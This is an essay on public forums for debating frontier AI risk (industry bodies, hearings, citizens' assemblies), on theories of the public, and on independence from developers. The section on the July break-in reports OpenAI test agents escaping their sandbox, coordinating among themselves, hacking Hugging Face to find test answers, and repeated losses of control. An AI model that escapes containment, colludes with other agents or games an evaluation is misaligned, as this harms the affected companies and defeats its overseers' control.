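# Public forums for debating frontier AI risk and their independence from AI developers

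## Frontier AI risk and the kinds of forum that could debate it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools and often the internet, with little human direction. Few companies train these systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known of these developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. A model can therefore belong to the frontier without being the best on the market.

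Developers know the most about what can go wrong with their systems, but they also profit from selling them. This explains the interest in public forums, which are standing or temporary settings where people outside industry and government can hear evidence, question those responsible and state a judgement. A "public" is a group of people who are affected by the same problem, recognise that they share it and can act on it together. Theorists disagree on whether people linked mainly by media can form a public.

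### The risks in dispute

Misuse occurs when someone gets an AI system's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control, which requires no malicious user, occurs when a system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". He said the median AI researcher in one survey saw a roughly 10% chance that the technology kills everyone.

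Others in the field put the danger far lower. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, called the probability of an existential catastrophe "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The magazine added that this was a personal judgement, not a measured rate. Scher's 10% is not a measured rate either, since it summarises what researchers believe about an event that has never happened. Delangue also has a business interest in the answer, because he was defending open models, which his company hosts.

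A partly different group of people worries about concentration of power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that the greatest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will come to mediate everything people read and hear. Some sceptics add that talk of doomsday distracts from nearer harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest firms over smaller rivals. That would be a case of capture, which means steering a public process towards the interests of those it should scrutinise.

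Policies that reduce one of these risks can increase another. Confining frontier development to a few closely supervised companies might reduce misuse and loss of control, but it would give those companies more power. Releasing models openly spreads the power but makes safeguards harder to enforce. Test results can inform the choice between these policies but cannot settle it, because it depends on which danger people would rather live with.

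### What outsiders learned about the July break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarised Hugging Face's reconstruction, which traced about 17,600 steps the agents took from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the platform's systems. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents had skipped the assigned challenge and were looking for reference solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and found no effect on other customers' models.

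Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. In its account, published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards and called the attack a "warning shot". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that some 700 had joined the attack. According to Exame, METR's investigators also said their work was limited by the enormous size of the logs, by activity that had left no record, and by their use of other AI agents to help read the logs.

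The evidence was in OpenAI's logs, which the company had not been reading closely. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. A coalition of 15 states then demanded transparency from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said OpenAI had "released" the model in July, whereas OpenAI had said the incident occurred during internal tests of a model the public could not use. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with a deadline of 1 October for answers and documents, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026).

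California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state counted 27 such incidents that the company had made public, IBTimes UK reported. If both figures hold, outsiders knew of about a third of the cases. The alleged losses of control do not amount to 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. California also complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by NPR said that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

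CNA reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* that OpenAI and other firms had often revealed agent breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI published a new disclosure framework on 16 September and promised to err on the side of transparency.

Government has its own financial stake in the AI industry, though this did not stop California from suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cited a finding that the state had drawn $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money had helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

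### The letter, the essays and the accord

On 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that developers might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said that each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but left the decision to use them for later.

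Amodei took up the theme under his own name on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. And the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents hitting targets nobody had assigned; he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He proposed three steps:

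- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like that of an employee;
- common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, with government support;
- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan gives tasks to companies, evaluators and governments. Amodei also wrote that society must have a say in how the technology is used, and that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation.

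Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same pledge on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, answered "Dario is right." The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang objected in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the laboratories engage them and define the thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang called for an independent citizens' assembly.

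By late November, Amodei was calling for legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators would be able to block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei described such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and continued to reject a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

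Evaluators had by then started work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this but wrote that the laboratories were not granting the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worried that mandatory tests and audits might lack enforcement, and asked who would decide what a risk report must contain and whether it was adequate.

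The White House had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Each company undertakes to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all these measures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

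In the latest step, officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these as 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date.

Trump had also announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord,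 Executive Orders* (2026) that the task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities. Consumers and religious organizations may therefore get a hearing, but neither account mentions any requirement that developers answer them.

### Six kinds of setting

People use "forum", "dialogue" and "consultation" loosely, which hides differences in power. The important differences are in who may speak, who may question and who must answer. Much of this depends on the convener, the body that calls a forum, sets its question and receives its result.

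An industry body is an association of companies with its own agenda. An expert panel consists of specialists whom a convener appoints to assess evidence and write a report. In a legislative hearing, elected members take testimony on the record. A multi-stakeholder conference gathers invited delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, usually for a few days, and often ends in a joint statement. In a public consultation, the convener publishes questions and collects replies from anyone who wants to respond.

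A citizens' assembly recruits its members by lottery (also called random selection or sortition), usually balanced to match the population. Members hear evidence, deliberate over several sessions and issue recommendations. Deliberating here means giving reasons, listening to opposing ones and being open to changing one's mind before judging. "Mini-public" is the general term for small groups like this, including deliberative polls, in which a random sample answers the same questions before and after discussion.

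| Setting | Who may speak | Who may question | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Member companies and their guests | Member companies | Nobody, as far as outsiders are concerned |
| Expert panel | The specialists and those they invite | The specialists | The panel owes its convener a report; developers reply if they choose, unless a law obliges them |
| Legislative hearing | Witnesses whom the committee calls | Legislators | Witnesses, where the committee uses a subpoena |
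| Multi-stakeholder conference | Invited delegates | Other delegates, as the programme allows | Nobody |
| Public consultation | Anyone who replies | The convener, who writes the questions | The convener, where a law or promise requires a published response |
| Citizens' assembly | Members and the witnesses they hear | Members | The convener, if it has promised a reply; witnesses come by consent |

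Legislators can compel developers to answer questions, but the public can only watch the hearing. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people ask the questions and have days to follow up, but developers can decline to attend. A forum on frontier AI that lets the public question developers and compels them to answer would need legal powers from a legislature or regulator. Developers are not required to answer a letter of questions such as Hawley's unless a subpoena follows. Courts can also force disclosure, as may yet happen in California, but only on the legal claims before them and only from the parties and witnesses in the case.

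Uptake, meaning what decision-makers do with a forum's conclusions and the reasons they give for rejecting them, varies just as much. The convener of a consultation can acknowledge the responses and change nothing. If the convener of an assembly has promised a reasoned reply, there is at least a record of which conclusions were rejected and why.

Opinion polls are not in the table. Respondents answer a sponsor's questions and cannot ask their own, so the results depend on the sample and the wording as well as on what people think. Politicians still respond to public opinion. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reported that lawmakers were under growing pressure to curb or slow AI from voters who feared job losses and social upheaval. Legislators can tell from that pressure that people want something done, but they learn little about whether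 a waiting period should last 14 days or 90, or who should appoint the auditor.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, set up in 2023, belongs in the first row of the table. It describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations that promote their members' common interests. Charities fall under a different section. The Forum names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on its front page. Member fees fund it, and an operating board of representatives from the member organisations oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It has also described a global advisory board of people from academia and civil society who inform its work.

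The Forum's stated purposes are to identify best practices and support standards for frontier AI safety, advance research, and help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It publishes technical reports, including one on how companies test whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or mount advanced cyberattacks. Its tax category permits lobbying, but the Forum says it does none.

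This work is useful because engineers at competing firms may tell each other about a failed safeguard long before they would tell a newspaper, and common testing methods make companies' results easier to compare. However, members of the public have no right to attend, ask questions or receive replies. The Forum also lacks the independence a public forum would need. No interested party should control such a forum's money, convening, agenda, evidence, membership, medium or effect, but developers fund the Forum and fill its operating board. This is normal for a trade association and becomes a problem only if governments or journalists treat the Forum's conclusions as the outcome of a public debate.

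The signatories of the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings will have much the same make-up, but the accord includes the possibility that its measures will later become law or regulation.

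## Whether communication through media can make a public

Even a large hearing or citizens' assembly has room for only a tiny share of the people whom frontier AI affects. The rest follow the subject through newspapers, broadcasts, online platforms and, increasingly, AI systems that answer their questions. Whether a forum can expect them to judge its evidence, rather than only watch, depends on whether people connected only through media can form a public.

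Since the age of mass newspapers, writers have argued about whether communication through media can make a public. They disagree about what people must share to count as one: attention, a problem, a conversation or an organisation.

### Readers joined at a distance

The French sociologist Gabriel Tarde thought that a shared newspaper could be enough to make a public. In *L'Opinion et la foule* (1910), he described a public as physically separate people whose only bond is mental. They sit at home, each reading the same paper. They hold the same conviction or passion at the same time, and each knows that a great many others hold it too. That knowledge influences a reader even though he never sees the others and does not notice their effect on him.

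Tarde supported this with an everyday experience. A man reads what he takes for today's paper with great interest, then sees that it is a month old and stops caring. The facts are the same, but he has realised that he is reading them alone. Tarde did not think a simple preference for recent events could explain this. He argued that old subjects become topical once enough people attend to them, as Napoleon had in the France of his day. The French had also ignored fresh news from Africa and Asia during the Dreyfus affair, the dispute over a Jewish officer wrongly convicted of treason. Tarde's argument is only partly convincing, because people also want today's news while they can still do something about it.

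A public of this kind needs fast communication. During the French Revolution, Paris newspapers reached the south two or three times a week, eight days after they came out. Tarde thought this too slow to give readers a sense of thinking the same thing together. In the nineteenth century the railway and the telegraph removed the delay. Size also matters. Tarde did not count a small circle of scholars who corresponded as a public, because they knew each other personally.

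Tarde thought publics were more tolerant than crowds, because a person can belong to several publics but to only one crowd at a time. But he did not think publics were wise. A journalist works on his readers day after day, and the readers strengthen his influence by influencing one another. Tarde's example was Édouard Drumont, whose writing turned scattered anti-Jewish feeling into a collective force. A newspaper can therefore unite strangers and give them power without helping them weigh evidence.

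The American literary scholar Michael Warner, writing around 2002, thought a public needs even less than a shared conviction. In his account, a public forms when somebody addresses it, and strangers join by paying attention. This takes more than one text, because each has to circulate among earlier texts it replies to and later ones that may be written in reply. Warner also noticed that the actions people attribute to a public, such as scrutinising, rejecting or judging, are things a reader does. A public made only by address can form an opinion of a company, but it has no means of making the company change.

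### Bystanders and people affected

The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that the public existed in the sense that democratic theory required. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who cannot quite stay awake. He cited a study of Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, in which 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted. About a quarter of the non-voters interviewed said that politics did not interest them at all. Lippmann sympathised, since he spent most of his own time on public affairs and still could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question.

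Lippmann's argument rests on a distinction between the people directly involved in a dispute and the public, who take an interest but can affect the outcome only by supporting or opposing those people. The public's membership changes with the dispute. Farmers are the public in a railway strike, and railway workers may be the public when farmers want a tariff. Lippmann called the public a "mere phantom" because he could find no fixed body of citizens directing events.

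Lippmann's public joins a dispute late, decides which side is right, and leaves before the dispute is over. He still thought it could help by opposing whoever is trying to get their way by force, so that the people who understand the problem can settle it by agreement. To do this, the public needs simple outward signs of which side is defending a workable rule. The scheme is modest and realistic, but it works only if everyone with a serious stake has a place in the settlement. If developers and officials settle the rules for frontier AI between themselves, public pressure will have helped to produce an agreement that leaves out the people who bear the risk.

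The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this. According to Bernard, who has compared the two men's writings, Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books in *The New Republic* and called one of them "the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned". But Dewey had doubts about Lippmann's remedy, and he set out his own view in a 1927 book.

Dewey defined a public as everyone so seriously affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that those consequences need systematic control. A conversation between two people is private as long as its effects stop with them, but if they are planning to monopolise a market, it concerns many others. Dewey's model was the blood feud, which began as a quarrel between two parties and drew in whole families for generations. Once people recognised the wider damage, those caught up in the feud had a common interest in stopping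 it, so they set up rules and appointed officials to enforce them. A public acts through such officials. Dewey expected one to form where consequences reach far in space or time, recur regularly or cannot be undone.

He admitted that the public of the 1920s was failing to find itself. People felt the effects of distant decisions without tracing them to their causes. They also belonged to too many overlapping publics to keep up with any of them. One of his examples was the plant at Muscle Shoals, where the US government had set out to make nitrogen compounds during the First World War. Deciding what to do with it afterwards involved questions of chemistry, farming, industry and finance, which few voters had the time or knowledge to judge. While politicians argued, inventors found cheaper ways of making the same product.

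Dewey wanted better inquiry, wider publication of its results and, above all, conversation in local communities. He thought print could inform people, but that they would remain a half-formed public until they talked things over face to face. Lippmann thought any sound theory had to take citizens' inattention as given, whereas Dewey thought it resulted from conditions that people could change. The Chicago figures fit both views.

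### The public sphere and its decline

In *The Public Sphere*, an encyclopedia article, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1964) defined the public sphere as a realm of social life, open to all citizens, in which something approaching public opinion can form. Citizens act as a public body, he wrote, when they confer without restriction and are free to meet and to publish their opinions. While they do so, they are neither doing private business nor obeying a state bureaucracy. Prejudices and habits of mind can exist without such discussion, but public opinion, as Habermas used the term, requires people who reason together. By that standard, a poll of people who have never discussed frontier AI measures their attitudes, not public opinion.

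Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, published in German in 1962 and in English in 1989, traces how this discussion arose and declined. Feudal rulers had displayed their majesty before their subjects. Later, merchants and other educated people began to meet in coffee houses and salons, read the same journals and criticise the use of power. Critics have pointed out that these circles shut out most women and workers. Habermas argued that the commercial mass media, advertising and public relations then turned this debating public into consumers of ready-made opinions, and that "publicity", which had meant exposing power to scrutiny, came to mean promotion.

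Habermas thought that modern publicity had partly revived feudal display. In *Excavations*, a commentary on Habermas's book, Goode finds the resemblance weak, because feudal rulers performed before the people and never claimed to act on behalf of a public. A company that says it is building AI for everyone's benefit does make such a claim, and other people can test it.

Habermas returned to the subject in a 2022 essay on digital platforms. He argued that citizens' own initiatives begin in face-to-face talk, but that only mass communication can gather many voices into influential opinions. Journalists and editors had selected and checked its content. Platforms let anyone publish, and they move much discussion into spaces that are half private and half public. People who spend their time there may stop thinking of the public sphere as shared with all their fellow citizens. Hofmann (2023), in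 *Political Deliberation vs. Social Media Branding in Crisis-Prone Capitalist Democracies*, reads the essay as a renewal of the 1962 thesis, with political branding aimed at citizens as consumers.

Habermas's diagnosis has been better received than his remedy. Pooley and Jansen (2024) object that he mainly wants to prop up journalists' role as gatekeepers, which they call nostalgic. They do not see how the kind of debate he favours could take place in media that depend on profit unless societies change how they pay for media.

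Habermas thinks people learn by contradicting each other in public debate, and he does not expect them to end in agreement. Voters, parliaments and courts make the final decision, rather than the public debate itself. But citizens must be able to see some connection between what they argued and voted for and what their government does. If they never see one, they have reason to stop taking part.

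### The case against calling an audience a public

A sceptic can combine these ideas into a short argument:

1. A public must be able to reply to what it hears, recognise itself as a group with a common problem, and act on that problem.
2. Mass media give an audience none of these abilities.
3. An audience is therefore not a public.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the list of abilities in the first premise is disputable. Tarde and Warner would not require action, and Lippmann would not require reply. The best objection to the full list is that millions of people cannot all answer one another, so a strict reading would mean that no country has a public. A looser reading avoids this by requiring only that some members can reply and that the rest can hear them and take sides.

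The ability to reply also belongs on the list because if people cannot contradict the person who describes their problem to them, that person decides what the problem is. Drumont's readers, for example, recognised themselves as a group and had political force, but the Jewish threat that united them was an invention.

The premise that a media audience cannot reply is false as a general claim, because anyone on an online platform can answer in public. Early radio listeners could hardly reply. Newspaper readers had some influence, since Tarde remarked that a journalist never forgets his public's tastes, but an editor who loses a subscriber may never learn why. The sceptic can still make the narrower claim that media let people speak without obliging anyone to respond, as when a developer ignores ten thousand comments under a video.

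Tarde's newspaper readers are a counterexample to the claim that an audience cannot recognise itself. The sceptic's best answer is that they recognise one another only as readers, whereas Dewey's public needs a common problem. For example, an employer and an employee may watch the same programme about AI and jobs, one hoping to save on wages and the other afraid of losing theirs. But people harmed by the same fault in different cities often cannot discover that it is the same fault until a reporter connects the cases. Media can therefore provide the knowledge that Dewey's public lacks, though they do this less well when each user sees a different selection of news and cannot tell what others have seen.

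The argument is weakest on action. Tarde observed that readers who never meet can create currents of opinion strong enough to push parliaments into passing laws. Lippmann's bystanders vote, boycott and strike. The American voters who have pressed lawmakers to curb AI are a current example. Such action can block a proposal or remove a politician, but it is too crude to settle the details of a rule.

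The sceptic has therefore shown that receiving the same message makes people only an audience. An audience can still become a public, which is a set of people who can act together on a problem they share. Tarde described this happening in France during the Revolution, when newspaper readers went on to form clubs and hold meetings in cafés. Before the Revolution, talk in cafés and salons had come first and had produced a reading public.

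### Lasting groups and brief samples

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han follow Dewey and argue that feedback loops hold a public together after it has formed. Members bring their own interests and beliefs to a group, which uses them to work out a common view of its problem. That view, and the experience of winning or losing together, then changes how members understand their own interests. They bring the changed interests back to the group, and the cycle repeats. In their account, a public is this continuing relationship, and part of it may take place through technology.

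Farrell and Han developed the account as a criticism of research on AI and democracy. They argue that too much of that research deals with random selection and deliberation, ideas that AI developers have also funded. They suspect that engineers like mini-publics because these seem to offer democracy without the struggle for power. In a mini-public, a sample of strangers is supposed to reason about the common good and set aside private interests. Farrell and Han respond that people mostly acquire their politics in families, congregations, unions and causes rather than alone, and that they enter public life to get something for the groups they belong to.

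Farrell and Han also make an argument about stability. A political faction that loses an election will accept the result only if it expects a fair chance of winning later and trusts its opponents to step down when they lose. These expectations come from repeated dealings between organised groups. They borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of loyalty, a commitment that leads people to stay and argue when they could leave. An assembly that meets for a few weekends and then dissolves has little opportunity to build this loyalty.

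Farrell and Han's first case is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to patients across the United States, which David Robinson studied in *Voices in the Code* (2022). How it weighs age, medical history and other factors can decide who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate but later had to make room for patients and donors' families. These groups had different interests and ideas of fairness. They met repeatedly over ten years, far longer than anyone had planned, and reached a compromise that most could accept, though few thought it ideal. In Farrell and Han's view, they had by then become a public because they had learned to settle their differences without giving up their interests.

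The other case is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota. It brings together 46 Islamic centres and related community groups, about 500 childcare centres, a network of churches, organisers in white working-class rural areas, and young adults on ten college campuses. In 2023 it was a core part of the coalition behind a large package of state welfare laws, which passed although its supporters had only a one-vote majority in the state Senate.

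The coalition had nearly broken up the year before. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in ISAIAH were furious, while the Muslim coalition, Black barbershop members and part of the rural membership approved. Leaders from all sides met, restated their common goals, agreed where each group could pursue its own, and decided to stay together. They had practice, because ISAIAH's organisers met for four hours every other Monday, and representatives of its member groups met for three hours each month, to negotiate such conflicts.

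Farrell and Han chose these two successes to illustrate an idea, so the cases are not evidence of how often lasting groups succeed. Much of the ISAIAH story comes from an interview credited jointly to Han and the group's former director, Doran Schrantz. Farrell and Han say ISAIAH is unusual and that they have sharpened the contrast with their opponents for clarity. They also concede that strong associations can do great harm, as civic groups in Weimar Germany did by helping the Nazis rise.

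Defenders of random selection, such as Landemore, believe that a large and varied sample can represent the whole population and use its range of knowledge to find better solutions. They have a good reply to Farrell and Han on membership, which is that a lasting group includes only the people who joined it. Someone with two jobs and no church or union is unlikely to attend a four-hour meeting on a Monday, but has the same chance as anyone else of being selected in a lottery. The kidney case also shows how organised experts can dominate a debate before the people with most at stake join it.

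Amodei wrote in September 2026 that dangerous swarms of agents might be 6 to 12 months away. The kidney negotiations lasted a decade, but a convener can recruit a random sample within months.

Farrell and Han point out that President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France appear to have done little for public discontent. Defenders can fairly answer that an assembly's recommendations fail when the government declines to adopt them, and that governments ignore unions and churches too. But a union still exists the following year and can try again. Farrell and Han accept randomly selected juries in a supporting role, and think longer-lasting assemblies would work better because members would have time to develop common interests.

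The disagreement is about which part of a public decision is hardest. A random sample is well suited to reaching a judgement that does not simply favour whoever was already organised, but keeping that judgement in force for years, against opponents who want it repealed, takes an organisation. A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model to build the next one would need both the sample and the organisation.

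### Four groups around frontier AI

The definitions give different results for groups that already take part in the AI debate, or could. The most familiar setting is a broadcast panel. Fair Observer, an online magazine, described a 2026 edition of the BBC News series *AI Decoded* in which experts compared closed, open-source and open-weight AI. (Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models.) At the end, the technology writer Stephanie Hare said people in liberal democracies have "the luxury of discussing" whether AI should stay largely unregulated. Nate Soares, who warns of disaster from superintelligence, said leaders would have to coordinate to prevent it.

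The magazine's columnist asked how much that luxury is worth to citizens who have to challenge companies with billions to spend. At least one viewer therefore replied, as Warner's theory requires, but the column mentions no answer from the broadcaster or the panel. The columnist had first put the question to two chatbots, Claude and DeepSeek, and said their responses differed greatly in style, tone and substance.

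The table compares viewers like these with the 1,134 AI company staff who signed the open letter on pacing in July 2026, the users of a single chatbot, and residents who organise against a data centre planned for their town.

| Definition of a public | Viewers of the panel | Signatories of the letter | Users of one chatbot | Residents against a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarde: scattered people who know that they share a conviction at the same moment | Partly: they share an interest, but perhaps no conviction | Yes | No | Yes, when they follow the dispute in the same local media |
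| Lippmann: outsiders who support or oppose those directly involved | Yes, if they take a side | No, they work for the companies concerned | Yes, if they boycott the product or defend it | No, they are a party to the dispute |
| Dewey: affected people who perceive the consequences and organise to control them | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Habermas: citizens who confer freely | Only if they discuss it afterwards | Partly | No | Yes |
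| Warner: strangers who attend to something addressed to them | Yes | No, they address one | No | Partly: their leaflets address one |
| Farrell and Han: a lasting group with feedback between members and the whole | No | Only if they keep working together | No | Yes, if the group lasts |

The signatories only partly fit Dewey's account of a public. They recognise a common problem and have asked the government to act on it, but they also help to build the systems they are worried about, so they are parties to the transaction whose effects on others need control. Signing a finished text involves less discussion than Habermas had in mind, although some signatories presumably argued over the wording. In Warner's terms, the public consists of the people who read the letter.

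The users of one chatbot may be the weakest candidate for a public, even if there are many millions of them. Each reads answers written only for them and cannot see what the others were told. They give plenty of feedback through ratings, complaints and cancelled subscriptions, but it goes to the developer and not to other users. They also fail Dewey's test, because they are customers who deal with the company directly, while a public would include people who have never used the product but are harmed by it. Users might begin to act as a public if the developer withdrew a model that many of them relied on and they found each other elsewhere to protest.

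The residents come closest to being a public, and they satisfy most of the definitions. They can meet, contradict the company's account of the project, and take their objections to officials who control planning permission. Lippmann, however, would count them as parties to the dispute. His public would be people with no direct stake who may take sides, such as those in the next town. The residents' problem is also likely to be noise, water, land or the price of electricity. They may win without ever discussing whether the models trained in the building could escape human control, which is what most worries the letter's signatories.

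### Harms that people have not yet felt

Many of the gravest consequences attributed to frontier AI are predictions. Dewey required people to perceive the consequences that affect them, but this seems to include predicted ones. He wrote that perceiving consequences leads people to try to secure some and avoid others, and people can only avoid what has not yet happened. The residents, for example, organise before anyone has built the data centre. However, they can visit a town that already has one, while people worried about AI permanently escaping control have no existing case to examine.

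Lippmann was less hopeful. He assumed the public would not anticipate a problem much before the crisis was obvious, and would leave even unaccountable power alone as long as it caused no crisis, so someone else had to challenge it first. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this pattern. Researchers had long warned that AI agents might get out of control, but it was after agents had broken into a real company that attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. Like the officials in Dewey's theory, they acted on behalf of people who had mostly not organised themselves. The damage known so far is slight compared with what the warnings describe, so it gives the public only a partial idea of the problem.

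A public that organises around a prediction risks working on the wrong problem. Lippmann used Thomas Malthus's forecast to explain that a problem arises when two related things change at different rates, but the forecast also illustrates this risk. Malthus calculated around 1800 that England's population would double every 25 years while its food supply grew by a fixed amount. Seven million people had enough to eat in 1800, but by 1850 there would be 28 million people and food for 21 million. Food production grew faster than he had assumed, and population did not, so the shortage did not come when he had predicted.

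Lippmann added that lower birth rates would also have prevented the shortage. A warning can therefore fail to come true because it was mistaken or because people heeded it, and it may be difficult to tell which afterwards. Dewey saw a danger on the other side, since he thought people would have destroyed most past inventions as wicked if they had foreseen the long-term effects on their habits.

One way round the difficulty is to treat exposure to a risk as a consequence that people already bear. Neighbours of a chemical plant have a common problem before any leak, because somebody else is deciding how much danger they live with. Everyone within reach of an AI system whose developer cannot rule out losing control of it could be said to have the same kind of problem. But exposure matters only if the danger is real, and someone who agrees with Delangue that the chance of catastrophe is close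 to zero will see no common problem. People would have to examine the evidence together before they could know whether they were a public in Dewey's sense, and most have neither the occasion nor the time.

The case for random selection is therefore strongest for predicted harms. Few people have a personal reason to spend their evenings discussing the risk of losing control of AI, which may never happen, so a group like ISAIAH is unlikely to form around it unaided. A lottery can bring people together to study the question whether or not it already worries them. But after they disband, their recommendations will have no organised supporters unless a union, a coalition of congregations or a residents' group takes them up.

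## What independence from developers means

Anyone who organises an assembly on frontier AI has to pay for it, word its question, find witnesses and decide who receives the recommendations. Whoever does any of these tasks gains some control over what the members conclude. A forum is independent of developers when no developer or group of developers acting together has that control.

### Seven lines of independence

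Developers can gain control over a forum through its money, convening, agenda, evidence, membership and staff, medium or effect. A forum can lose its independence in any one of these seven areas and keep it in the others. The table gives an invented example for each area, based on an assembly about whether developers should have to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

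| Line | How the assembly could lose it while keeping the others |
|---|---|
| Money | A university runs the assembly, but a developer pays for it in monthly instalments and may stop at any time. |
| Convening | A public fund pays, but the assembly meets only when a developer asks for it. The developer asks six months after releasing the model in dispute. |
| Agenda | The organisers let a developer word the question. Members discuss how to share the gains from faster AI, and never whether to slow it down. |
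| Evidence | Members may ask anything, but the only records of agents escaping control belong to a developer, which chooses the ones to release. |
| Membership and staff | The lottery is fair, but the people who chair the small groups and write up the notes are on leave from a developer and expect to go back. |
| Medium | Members meet online, and a developer's chatbot summarises each session. The summaries omit a minority's objection, and nobody rereads the transcripts. |
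| Effect | The assembly recommends the 60-day wait, but the government has promised to act only on recommendations that developers accept. |

A developer can take part in any of these without controlling it. For example, if the developer pays a tenth of the costs and the organisers could replace the money within a week, they can ignore its wishes.

### Neutrality, expertise and the presence of industry

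Independence from developers is different from neutrality, which means taking no side. An independent assembly should begin without a verdict but usually ends with one, and it remains independent whether or not developers like that verdict. A debate can also be neutral without being independent, for example if a developer hosts it and gives critics equal time but could cancel the next one if it disliked how the first went.

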